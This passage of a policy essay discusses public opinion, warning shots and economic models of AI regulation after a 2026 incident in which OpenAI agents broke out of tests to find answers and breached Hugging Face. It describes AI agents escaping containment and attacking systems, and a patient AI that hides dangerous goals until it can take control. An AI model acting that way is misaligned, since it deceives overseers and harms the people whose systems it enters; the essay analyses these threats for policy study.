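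The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. OpenAI had admitted the breach a week before the July sessions, but more details came out over the following weeks. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed real to them.

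Conservatives then accepted regulation grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that no rules would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals also supported the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

The result is plausible, but Engagious did not run a controlled trial, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The August participants may also have been easier to persuade for reasons unrelated to the script. Engagious doesn't name a client or give the number of participants or their scores, so nobody else can judge the size of the effect.

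The story's effect on policy may also have been small, even if its effect on worry was large. Participants in July had already supported the six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the story mostly gave them a stronger reason for a view they already held.

### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much more careful experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and operated nationally or internationally. Because the features are assigned at random, a feature that appears more often in the chosen proposals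 must be influencing the choice.

Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety roughly 56 percent of the time and those that favoured innovation roughly 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. This was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak to distinguish from chance in China. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This is a reason to doubt that public pressure will produce a treaty between the United States and China.

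People who considered AI riskier or less predictable favoured safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that public preferences are "endogenous to AI development itself", and compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion has reacted strongly to prominent events. If they are right, an accident that makes AI seem riskier should make people favour safety more strongly. But they randomised the proposals, not people's sense of risk, and they did not show anyone an accident. People who already see AI as risky may differ from others in many ways, so making others see it that way might not give them the same preferences.

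A researcher would have to randomly assign who hears about an accident to measure its effect directly. One group could read about the Hugging Face breach, another about a similar hack by human criminals, and a third about something unrelated. All three would answer questions about AI rules and rank AI among other issues, both right after reading and two months later. Detecting a rise in support for AI rules from 60 to 66 percent would take about 1,000 people per group. If support was already 89 percent, the ranking would probably be more informative.

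### How much people care

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely did name it.

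Low salience therefore explains the lack of federal rules better than public opposition does. President Trump and Speaker Johnson rejected regulation in September although large majorities wanted it, and they could reasonably expect few people to base their vote on the issue. Voters who cared had no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Public opinion on specific policies also had little effect. Only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but the most prominent bills in Congress that autumn would have overridden or suspended state laws.

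The salience of AI rose after July. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August and 21 percent in early October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, though far behind inflation at 61 percent. Ten points of that rise came after the August poll, when Reuters had revealed the takeover of the German wiki and employees of AI companies had issued their warnings. The breach may have made those warnings more believable, but Navigator's figures suggest that it had less effect by itself. British opinion may have followed the same pattern, since YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of such warnings in September.

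In a different poll that month, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so it had no obvious reason to want that result. The two findings are compatible, because an issue can triple in importance from a very low level and still rank last.

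Higher salience also doesn't mean people want the rules a safety plan needs. In Jain's figures, roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not think extinction was likely, so they probably had jobs, children or data centres in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, as they had in July. Politicians responding to these voters might well pass a law against AI scams but not regulate the testing of new models.

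Nobody knows how long the increase will last, because Navigator's series ends in October. If the rise since December 2025 halved every three months (an invented rate), AI would be a top-five issue for 14 percent of Americans when the new Congress meets in January 2027. By April the figure would be between 10 and 11 percent, about where it was in August, and most committees would still be working on their bills.

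## Whether AI will give a usable warning in time

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect its early failures to do much to convince others of the danger. They reason that smaller failures will come before catastrophic ones, and that people will recognise these as warnings, blame AI development for them, and act before it is too late. If any of these steps fails, the warning does little good.

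In 2022, two people who later co-wrote *AI 2027* put numbers on versions of this argument in comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought a warning was 75 percent likely. He gave people working on AI safety a 50 percent chance of having a good plan for it, a 35 percent chance of then getting the plan carried out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would turn a catastrophe into a good outcome. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.7 percent, which Lifland considered fairly high for a single route to safety.

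Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning below 10 percent. If one came, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that it would move resources towards safety, and a 70 percent chance that this would be enough, for a combined chance of just under 6 percent. His total is not quite comparable with Lifland's, because Lifland counted only futures that the warning would rescue, while Larsen may have included some that would have gone well anyway. Unlike Larsen, Lifland expected warnings but doubted that they would change much.

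### Whether smaller failures come first

AI systems improve gradually, and companies run thousands of copies of them, so it seems likely that some weak system will attempt something dangerous and fail. The first system to try will also tend to be one that badly overestimates its chances of success.

The main objection is that a system might learn to judge its chances of taking control before it can succeed. Taking control from people, deceiving them and knowing whether an attempt would work are separate abilities. Suppose a system with dangerous goals can judge its odds well in 2027 but could not win until 2028. It would have a reason to behave well until then, so nobody would see a failed attempt, even though all of its abilities had grown smoothly. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes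 that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much less capable system than the one they should fear.

This objection holds only if every dangerous system is patient and judges its own abilities well. A single overconfident copy could reveal the problem. The events of 2026 give the hopeful side some support, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests so clumsily that they caused an outage and their victim noticed them. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers regarded the breach as the first real case of AI escaping its developer's control, and that its immediate consequences were limited.

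As far as anyone knows, though, those agents were looking for the answers to a test and had nothing to gain by waiting. Their failures show that impulsive systems give warnings, but are very weak evidence about patient ones, because a system that was still waiting to act would not appear in the record.

### Whether people recognise the warning

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can dismiss it as a bug that is easy to fix. Sceptics who promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot therefore haven't committed to treating any particular incident as one.

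Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so people joked about them. Early failures will usually look like this because the systems responsible are weak. Adults can laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI.

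Researchers can ask people in advance what would change their minds. A forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with sceptics who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. They said they would raise their estimate to 1 percent if evaluators found a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise it only to 0.25 percent. The sceptics may have misjudged how they would react to so many deaths, but their answers suggest that a harmless demonstration could persuade some people more than a deadly accident. A planner could ask officials similar questions and have them agree beforehand which result would justify stopping a company's training.

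The founder of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. ChatGPT was such a warning for the founder, who had long thought about whether machines could learn language and left a job in another field to start the group.

For contrast, the founder imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating end-of-life care. Campaigners who count on such a disaster may also neglect the slow work of persuasion that would help people understand it. This is a good reason not to rely on disasters, but as one reader replied, campaigners can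 persuade people now and keep draft laws ready for a crisis.

Another reader thought accidents were useful mainly to engineers, who study plane crashes to prevent the next one. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that AI companies can learn this way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The investigations of 2026 partly support this doubt. OpenAI could explain in detail how its containment and monitoring had failed, but Anthropic had to revise its account of why its models attacked real organisations.

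Some politicians recognised the July breach as a sign of something worse. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links their inquiries to growing concern about AI escaping human control. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his investigation. But five days later President Trump, who could veto any law Congress passed, called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

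### Whether people blame AI development

A disaster can make people want more AI. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to create a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was the wrong people having the technology, and that they must hurry to build a better pandemic defence system. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick. Anthropic made a milder version of this argument after the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, when it said the abilities the hackers had used were also crucial for defence.

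Inaccurate blame can still change policy. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had very little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready. But the same disaster could equally help officials who want a large military AI programme, and in several countries they may be better organised than those who want a ban.

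In 2026 most of the blame fell on one company's conduct. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, where he summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, a nonprofit legal group had sued OpenAI, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liability or a court order could make developers more careful, but neither would limit how capable their systems become. Senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. So far this step of the argument has little support.

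### Two disasters, eight criteria

In 2026 a group of researchers who favour halting work on superintelligence proposed eight criteria for an effective warning. The event must be likely, and early enough for people to react. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must produce a backlash against AI development instead of enthusiasm for it. A suitable policy response must also be available.

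The table applies the criteria to two disasters that people often suggest as warnings. The grades for the first seven criteria follow the researchers' reasoning. The researchers did not grade the last criterion because it depends more on politics than on the event, so its grades are based on the state of American legislation in late 2026.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI cyberattack on infrastructure |
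|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain: safeguards against misuse are imperfect | Pass: attackers already use AI, though defenders may fix flaws first |
| Timely | Uncertain: the pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI keeps improving | Pass: it needs little more than current AI |
| Visceral | Pass | Pass, if a service people depend on stops |
| Sudden | Pass | Uncertain: attacks may get worse gradually |
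| Unexpected | Pass | Uncertain: experts have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | Fail: AI's help would be hard to prove | Pass: investigators can often detect AI agents |
| Backlash | Fail: people would want AI for vaccines and monitoring | Uncertain: people may want AI for defence |
| Response available | Uncertain: testing bills exist, but preparedness is an easier choice | Uncertain: testing bills exist, but network security is an easier choice |

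A pandemic would do by far the most harm but would probably be the worse warning. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Proving that AI had helped somebody design a virus would be harder still, because the virus might show no trace of AI's help.

The best evidence of AI's role in an attack would be the attacker's conversations with a model. The company running the model might not have kept them, especially if its safeguards had not flagged them as dangerous, and it would have a motive to hide any it found. The attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or use an open model that no company monitors. Even if investigators did prove AI's role, doctors would already be using AI to find treatments, so a campaign to restrict it would seem badly timed.

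It is difficult to get people to notice cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was sophisticated and hit physical infrastructure, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, affected only the company's billing systems, but it drew more attention because it disrupted ordinary life more. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

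Americans may also get used to such attacks. One disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, though nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. A severe attack might well come from a hostile government during a wider crisis, and then the public would direct most of its anger at that government.

The July breach is a rough check on these criteria. It was sudden, OpenAI itself attributed it to AI, and lawmakers had proposals ready, but it barely disrupted ordinary people's lives and the backlash was mostly against one company. A forecaster using the criteria would have expected a weak response, and lawmakers produced letters and bills but no new federal rule. Still, the criteria are better understood as factors that raise the odds of a strong response than as requirements for one. Governments reacted strongly to the thinning of the ozone layer, which was not sudden, and to ChatGPT,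 which hurt nobody when it appeared.

### What COVID-19 implies

In early 2021 Soares advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. As he recalls in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he thought a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, should be far easier than a restriction on AI. Only a few researchers wanted to do such work, no large industry profited from it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. By October 2022 he thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", and he saw little reason to expect better from governments after an AI accident.

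Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that COVID-19 was only one example. He said governments sometimes handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, so he still had perhaps 10 percent hope that they would act sensibly on AI. Other readers listed successes, including the Y2K computer repairs, the American programme that helped dismantle Soviet weapons, and the tracking of dangerous asteroids. A reader who had worked on British pandemic policy had found officials easy to influence.

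These successes are less encouraging than they look. One commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value to the major powers, and companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. AI is extremely profitable, and governments want it for their armies. A defender of Soares added that Soares was claiming that controlling AI would require governments to do better than they ever had, not that they always fail.

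Part of his evidence is now out of date. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes an American policy framework for such research, released in May 2024, and a ban that the second Trump administration was preparing before the framework was fully in place. The American reaction weakens the claim that a warning of this size changes nothing. But the framework came more than four years after the pandemic began, and there was little international coordination. For anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years, that delay is nearly as discouraging as no reaction.

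A warning could also provoke a bad reaction. A researcher at Soares's institute once guessed that a warning well before human-level AI would have an 85 percent chance of making no major difference, a 12 percent chance of making things much worse and a 3 percent chance of making them much better, but stressed that these numbers were unreliable. The researcher reasoned that good AI policy requires getting many details right, and a frightening event changes only how afraid people are. Strict rules might also restrict the most careful developers first. However, people can work out the details beforehand, so this is mainly an argument against improvising policy after a warning.

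AI companies may be a more important audience for warnings than governments. Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, told So8res in replies that they hoped warnings would mostly change the behaviour of AI companies. Events in 2026 fit this better than they fit hopes for legislation, since OpenAI paused some of its training within four weeks of its announcement. Larsen had predicted a much larger response to a warning, with OpenAI moving most of its resources into safety research.

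### A threat to rulers themselves

Both sides of the COVID-19 exchange may be using the wrong comparison. Politicians can usually wait for a disaster before regulating medicines or food, because they are unlikely to be among the dead. An AI system that escaped control could kill everyone, including heads of government. If those leaders come to believe this, they should treat AI as they would a possible war, without needing a disaster first. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they could not agree on the terms.

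The comparison does show that rulers can take a new danger seriously based on a scientific argument. But governments that understood the bomb responded at first by building it, and the disarmament talks failed. Rulers who believe AI is immensely powerful could easily decide to build it too.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to control. In a passage quoted by a reader of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Yudkowsky points out that not every country can mine uranium and that centrifuges are hard to build. Nuclear bombs also don't make money, whereas he compares AI to a bomb that produces more gold the higher its owner turns it up, until at some unknown setting it ignites the atmosphere. Each owner would have a strong reason to turn it up a little further.

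Still, the argument is right that a disaster isn't strictly necessary, since the September warnings from AI company employees moved Congress without reporting one.

### Warnings that come too late

Even a warning that people recognise and blame on AI is useless if it comes after the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. The most convincing warnings tend to come last, because they require the most capable systems. One researcher, asked what would change their mind about the danger, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. A system able to do that and keep control might already be very hard to stop.

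Forecasts of how much time is left became much shorter in November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores since October 2025, up from about 15. It estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

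If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached that figure for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and noted that it put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent.

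Everyone who wrote the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts are quite uncertain. The group's methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. The 80 percent figure is an acknowledged guess, and METR's public report leaves out the specific evidence that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027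 somewhat below 50 percent.

The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported very little change in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Forecasts that can shift by more than a year in one report could shift back. But when Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress.

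Faster AI progress makes each warning less useful, even if the number of warnings stays the same. Suppose that, at the old pace, 18 months would pass between the first alarming escape by an AI system and the point of no return. At 1.7 times that pace, the gap is less than 11 months. A law that takes a year to pass and put into effect would then come too late, because legislatures do not speed up along with AI. A company could still pause in time, or a government could issue an order in time under powers it already has. Faster progress may help in one way, because alarming events will come closer together and public attention will have less time to fade between them.

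If a serious accident happened in January 2027 and Congress responded as quickly as it did to the sulfanilamide poisonings, a new law would take effect in October. That would be after the earliest of the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman researcher but well before the latest. The arrival of such a system need not be the point of no return. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to pass that point in 2027, though he considers it a realistic possibility. But he reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

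Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Decisions about warnings should also allow for both possibilities. If the short forecasts are right, a government that waits for clearer evidence than the July breach may not get it in time. If they are wrong, more warnings will probably follow, and a government that acted on the first one will need to be able to correct its mistakes.

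## Economic models of regulators who learn from harm

A government can wait for evidence before letting people rely on a new technology, or it can allow it and restrict it if it does harm. In economic models of this choice, the best policy depends on what society has observed so far. Some models favour going slowly and others favour going quickly, mostly because of different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether they can then stop using the technology.

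### Learning from quiet years

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At the start, nobody knows whether the new technology is safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster happens at a random time and damages every sector using the technology. Some of these sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

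The regulator in this model learns simply by waiting. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ the yearly rate at which disasters arrive if it is. Disasters never arrive if it is safe. After t years without a disaster, Bayes' rule gives a new probability:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.2 a year. Out of 100 possible worlds, 50 are dangerous, and about 18 of those would get through five years without a disaster, as would all 50 safe worlds. After five quiet years, the chance of being in a dangerous world is therefore 18 out of 68, or about 0.27. Ten quiet years would lower it to 0.12.

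A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck:

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back after a disaster. The loss is the value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on, minus what the new one produces after its damage. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the sectors with the least potential damage switch first and the others follow as confidence grows. If every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave far more of them stuck with the new technology.

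The case for waiting depends entirely on η. If every sector could switch back immediately, η would be zero, and a sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one, even if danger was likely. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools could come to rely on language models and be unable to give them up after learning that the models harmed students.

In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the affected sectors would be stuck with the technology afterward. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. The formula implies that only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 29 percent after 30, so most of the adoption comes late.

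A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. With growth of 3.8 percent, about 30 percent of sectors should have switched after 40 years, compared with 78 percent with slower growth. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. The result depends heavily on the damage being large and growing. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant in an appendix to the 2023 working paper, faster growth speeds up adoption.

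These dates don't apply if AI could change drastically within a few years. The model only works if the technology's growth rate is lower than the rate at which people discount the future (4 percent in the example), so it rules out explosive growth.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this by charging each sector for the expected damage it ignores. The tax should rise as the technology becomes more capable and fall as years pass without harm. It eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than the technology's growth rate. A single tax for all sectors may let the most harmful ones adopt first, for example if disinformation is profitable for social media companies. In that case, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can help.

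### Why quiet years can mislead

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the size of a disaster grows with capability, but its arrival rate is constant. A year without a disaster therefore counts as equally strong evidence of safety whether the system in use is weak or strong. This is a serious problem for AI, because the safe record of a chatbot that can't break into computers provides almost no evidence about an agent that can.

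Suppose instead that the yearly rate in a dangerous world starts at 0.01 and doubles every year as AI improves. Five years without a disaster then lower the probability that the world is dangerous from 0.5 to only 0.42, but the chance of a disaster in the coming year rises from 0.5 percent at the start to about 12 percent in year six. A regulator who assumed a constant rate of 0.2 would think this chance had fallen from 9 percent to 5 percent, and might relax the rules just as the risk was growing fastest.

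An AI system that waits to act until it can win is an even harder case. Its disaster rate before then is zero, so the years without a disaster should not change the regulator's belief at all.

A near miss can also outweigh a long quiet period. If an escape from a test environment is three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, one escape would raise the probability of danger from 0.27 to 0.52, which more than cancels the effect of the five quiet years in the first example. The model does not include near misses, although nearly all the AI incidents that governments reacted to in 2026 were near misses.

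Other economists model the danger as depending on what people build. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on environmental models in which the chance of a catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. It adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the danger. Producing that knowledge takes computing power that developers also need to advance AI. The main uncertainty is how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger, and waiting helps only if someone does that research.

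Another objection is that Acemoglu and Lensman's regulator needs to know the size of the damage in advance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that their framework does not cover how a regulator would learn this, and raises the possibility that a regulator greatly overestimates a catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman note that any chance of very large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small. That is sensible if the estimates are sound, but one exaggerated scenario could delay a useful technology for years.

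### Learning by using the technology

The regulator in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would learn just as fast even if nobody used the new technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use AI. The more people use it, the more likely they are to discover any harm.

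Gans's model has two periods. At the start, a planner chooses how widely people adopt AI. If AI turns out to be harmful, the damage exceeds the benefit, so the planner would want to abandon it in the second period. The planner can do so only if adoption is reversible.

The table applies this model to invented figures. AI provides a benefit of 1 in each period under full adoption, and a harmful AI also does damage of 3. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, and a laboratory would detect half of all real harms. Without learning, adopting AI would be worthwhile if the chance of harm was below one in three.

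| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best initial adoption, 30% chance of harm | Best initial adoption, 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 59% | 46% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 35 percent, adopting AI has an expected loss of 0.05 in the first period. The planner should still adopt it fully if adoption is reversible and use is the only way to learn whether it is harmful, because the option to continue only if AI proves safe is worth 0.585. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's result as showing that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head". A pause would delay both the benefits and the discovery of harm.

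The argument for full adoption fails if either assumption changes. If a laboratory can find the harm, there's no reason to expose the public to learn about it. If people can't reverse adoption, the planner should try AI on a limited scale, because a larger trial reveals more but leaves more people stuck with the technology. Gans's practical advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is closer to this limited trial than to full adoption, since it recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them.

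The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Lab tests can show whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they can't easily show how ten years of AI tutoring would affect students, because teachers and students would change their behaviour in response. The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit either category well, because the lab test itself caused the harm. Lab tests of agents that can escape are safe only if the containment works.

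Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator but gives too little weight to the harm it may do to others. The best policy limits how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit by working out how quickly it would proceed if it controlled the technology itself.

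This policy provably gives the best guaranteed result, however the company learns and however strongly its interests differ from society's within the range considered. If the company's private information is alarming, it may choose to go slower than the limit, which also benefits society. The regulator would have no reason to abandon the policy later, so it doesn't need to make a binding promise. But the limit is only as good as the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that treated every quiet year as equally reassuring would raise the limit too soon.

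### Liability after harm or restrictions before it

A regulator who has learned that a technology is harmful must still decide how to respond. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares four options: banning the technology's use, banning research on it, taxing its use according to the harm it does, and making those responsible pay after harm occurs. In the model, two technologies compete, and scientists choose which one to improve.

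In the main case, the first version of a harmful technology does more harm than good, but an improved version does more good than harm. Suppose the first version has a benefit of 10, the improved version has a benefit of 20, and each does harm of 15. A ban on research is the worst option, because people keep using the first version and nobody can improve it. A ban on use prevents the harm from the first version but also keeps people from using the improved one. A tax of 15 stops people from using the first version but still lets them use the improved one, so it does at least as well as a ban on use.

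Liability does at least as well as the tax because it also covers a competing technology that nobody has tested. Gans assumes that a government can tax only known harm, so the untested technology goes untaxed and attracts too many users. If that technology has a 40 percent chance of causing harm of 15, its expected harm is 6. Under a liability rule, users take that expected harm into account in advance, provided they can pay damages.

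The users and makers of a technology often can't pay for all the harm it causes. Gans limits payments to the value that the technology produces. If the untested technology is worth 10, its users and makers would pay at most 10 for harm of 15, so their expected cost would be only 4. The gap is much larger for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion that did $100 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1 percent of it.

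Gans's ranking of the four options therefore depends on the harm being moderate. Gans acknowledges that the case for a ban becomes stronger if even the improved version does more harm than good. Liability works well for false police tips and small break-ins, where a court can identify the company and the company can pay, but it would do little to discourage a gamble on a system that might escape human control.

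*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) favours restrictions before release. In its model, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. Taxes don't achieve the best outcome in this model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. A developer who is overconfident about safety would expect to cause little harm, and a trial can reveal the mistake before the public is harmed.

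### How oversight changes what regulators hear

In all of these models, the regulator receives honest evidence. In practice, regulators depend on people to report incidents, and people may stop reporting if no one acts on their reports. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an agency that receives about 42 reports a month (25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts) but can handle only half of the work.

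A simulation compared four rules for choosing which reports an agency handles: in order of arrival, at random, by priority, and by priority with an adjustment for variety. Each rule ran 100 times over 15 simulated months. As intended, the priority rule led the agency to handle reports with higher potential damage scores, averaging 559, compared with 181 when it took reports in order of arrival.

Cebrian and colleagues then made each group's willingness to report depend on how many of its reports the agency handled. Risks became rarer when the agency dealt with them and returned when it didn't. Expert reports increased, while reports from users and public testing declined. Security and alignment problems became less common, but content moderation and user experience problems came back, and the agency would see fewer reports about them even as they grew.

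The simulation shows only that such a feedback loop is possible, because Cebrian and colleagues wrote the loop into their equations and chose its strength. They also assumed that experts report more damaging risks, which largely explains why the priority rule favours experts. They tested the sorting rules on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations containing toxic content, but those data can't show whether ignored users stop reporting.

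Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for anyone who treats years without reported incidents as evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous world would produce 0.2 serious incidents a year, but the regulator hears of only half of them. Five years without a report should then lower the regulator's probability that the world is dangerous from 0.5 to 0.38. A regulator who thinks every incident gets reported would lower it to 0.27. The owner of a small website who reports strange edits by AI agents and never gets a reply may not report the next ones, and the regulator may then wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign of safety.

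### Politics and harms that end the game

Gans describes the adoption model as "a normative one", and the other models of regulation here are normative too. A government can use them to work out what an ideal regulator should do with a given set of beliefs, but not to estimate how likely a real government is to do it. None of them includes responses like the letters, failed bills and voluntary pledges that followed the July breach.

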